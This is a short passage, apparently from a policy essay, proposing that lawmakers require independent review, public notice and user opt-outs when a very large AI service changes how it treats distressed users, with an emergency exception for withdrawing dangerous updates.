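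Lawmakers could narrow the gap between the rules for tests and releases without removing protection from people in tests. They could require independent review and public notice whenever a very large service deliberately changes how it treats distressed users, whether the change reaches 1% of them or all. Asking a billion people to consent to every release would be impractical, but a company could let those who object keep the old behavior for a while. The rule would need an emergency exception so that a company like OpenAI could withdraw a dangerous update the same day without waiting for a review.
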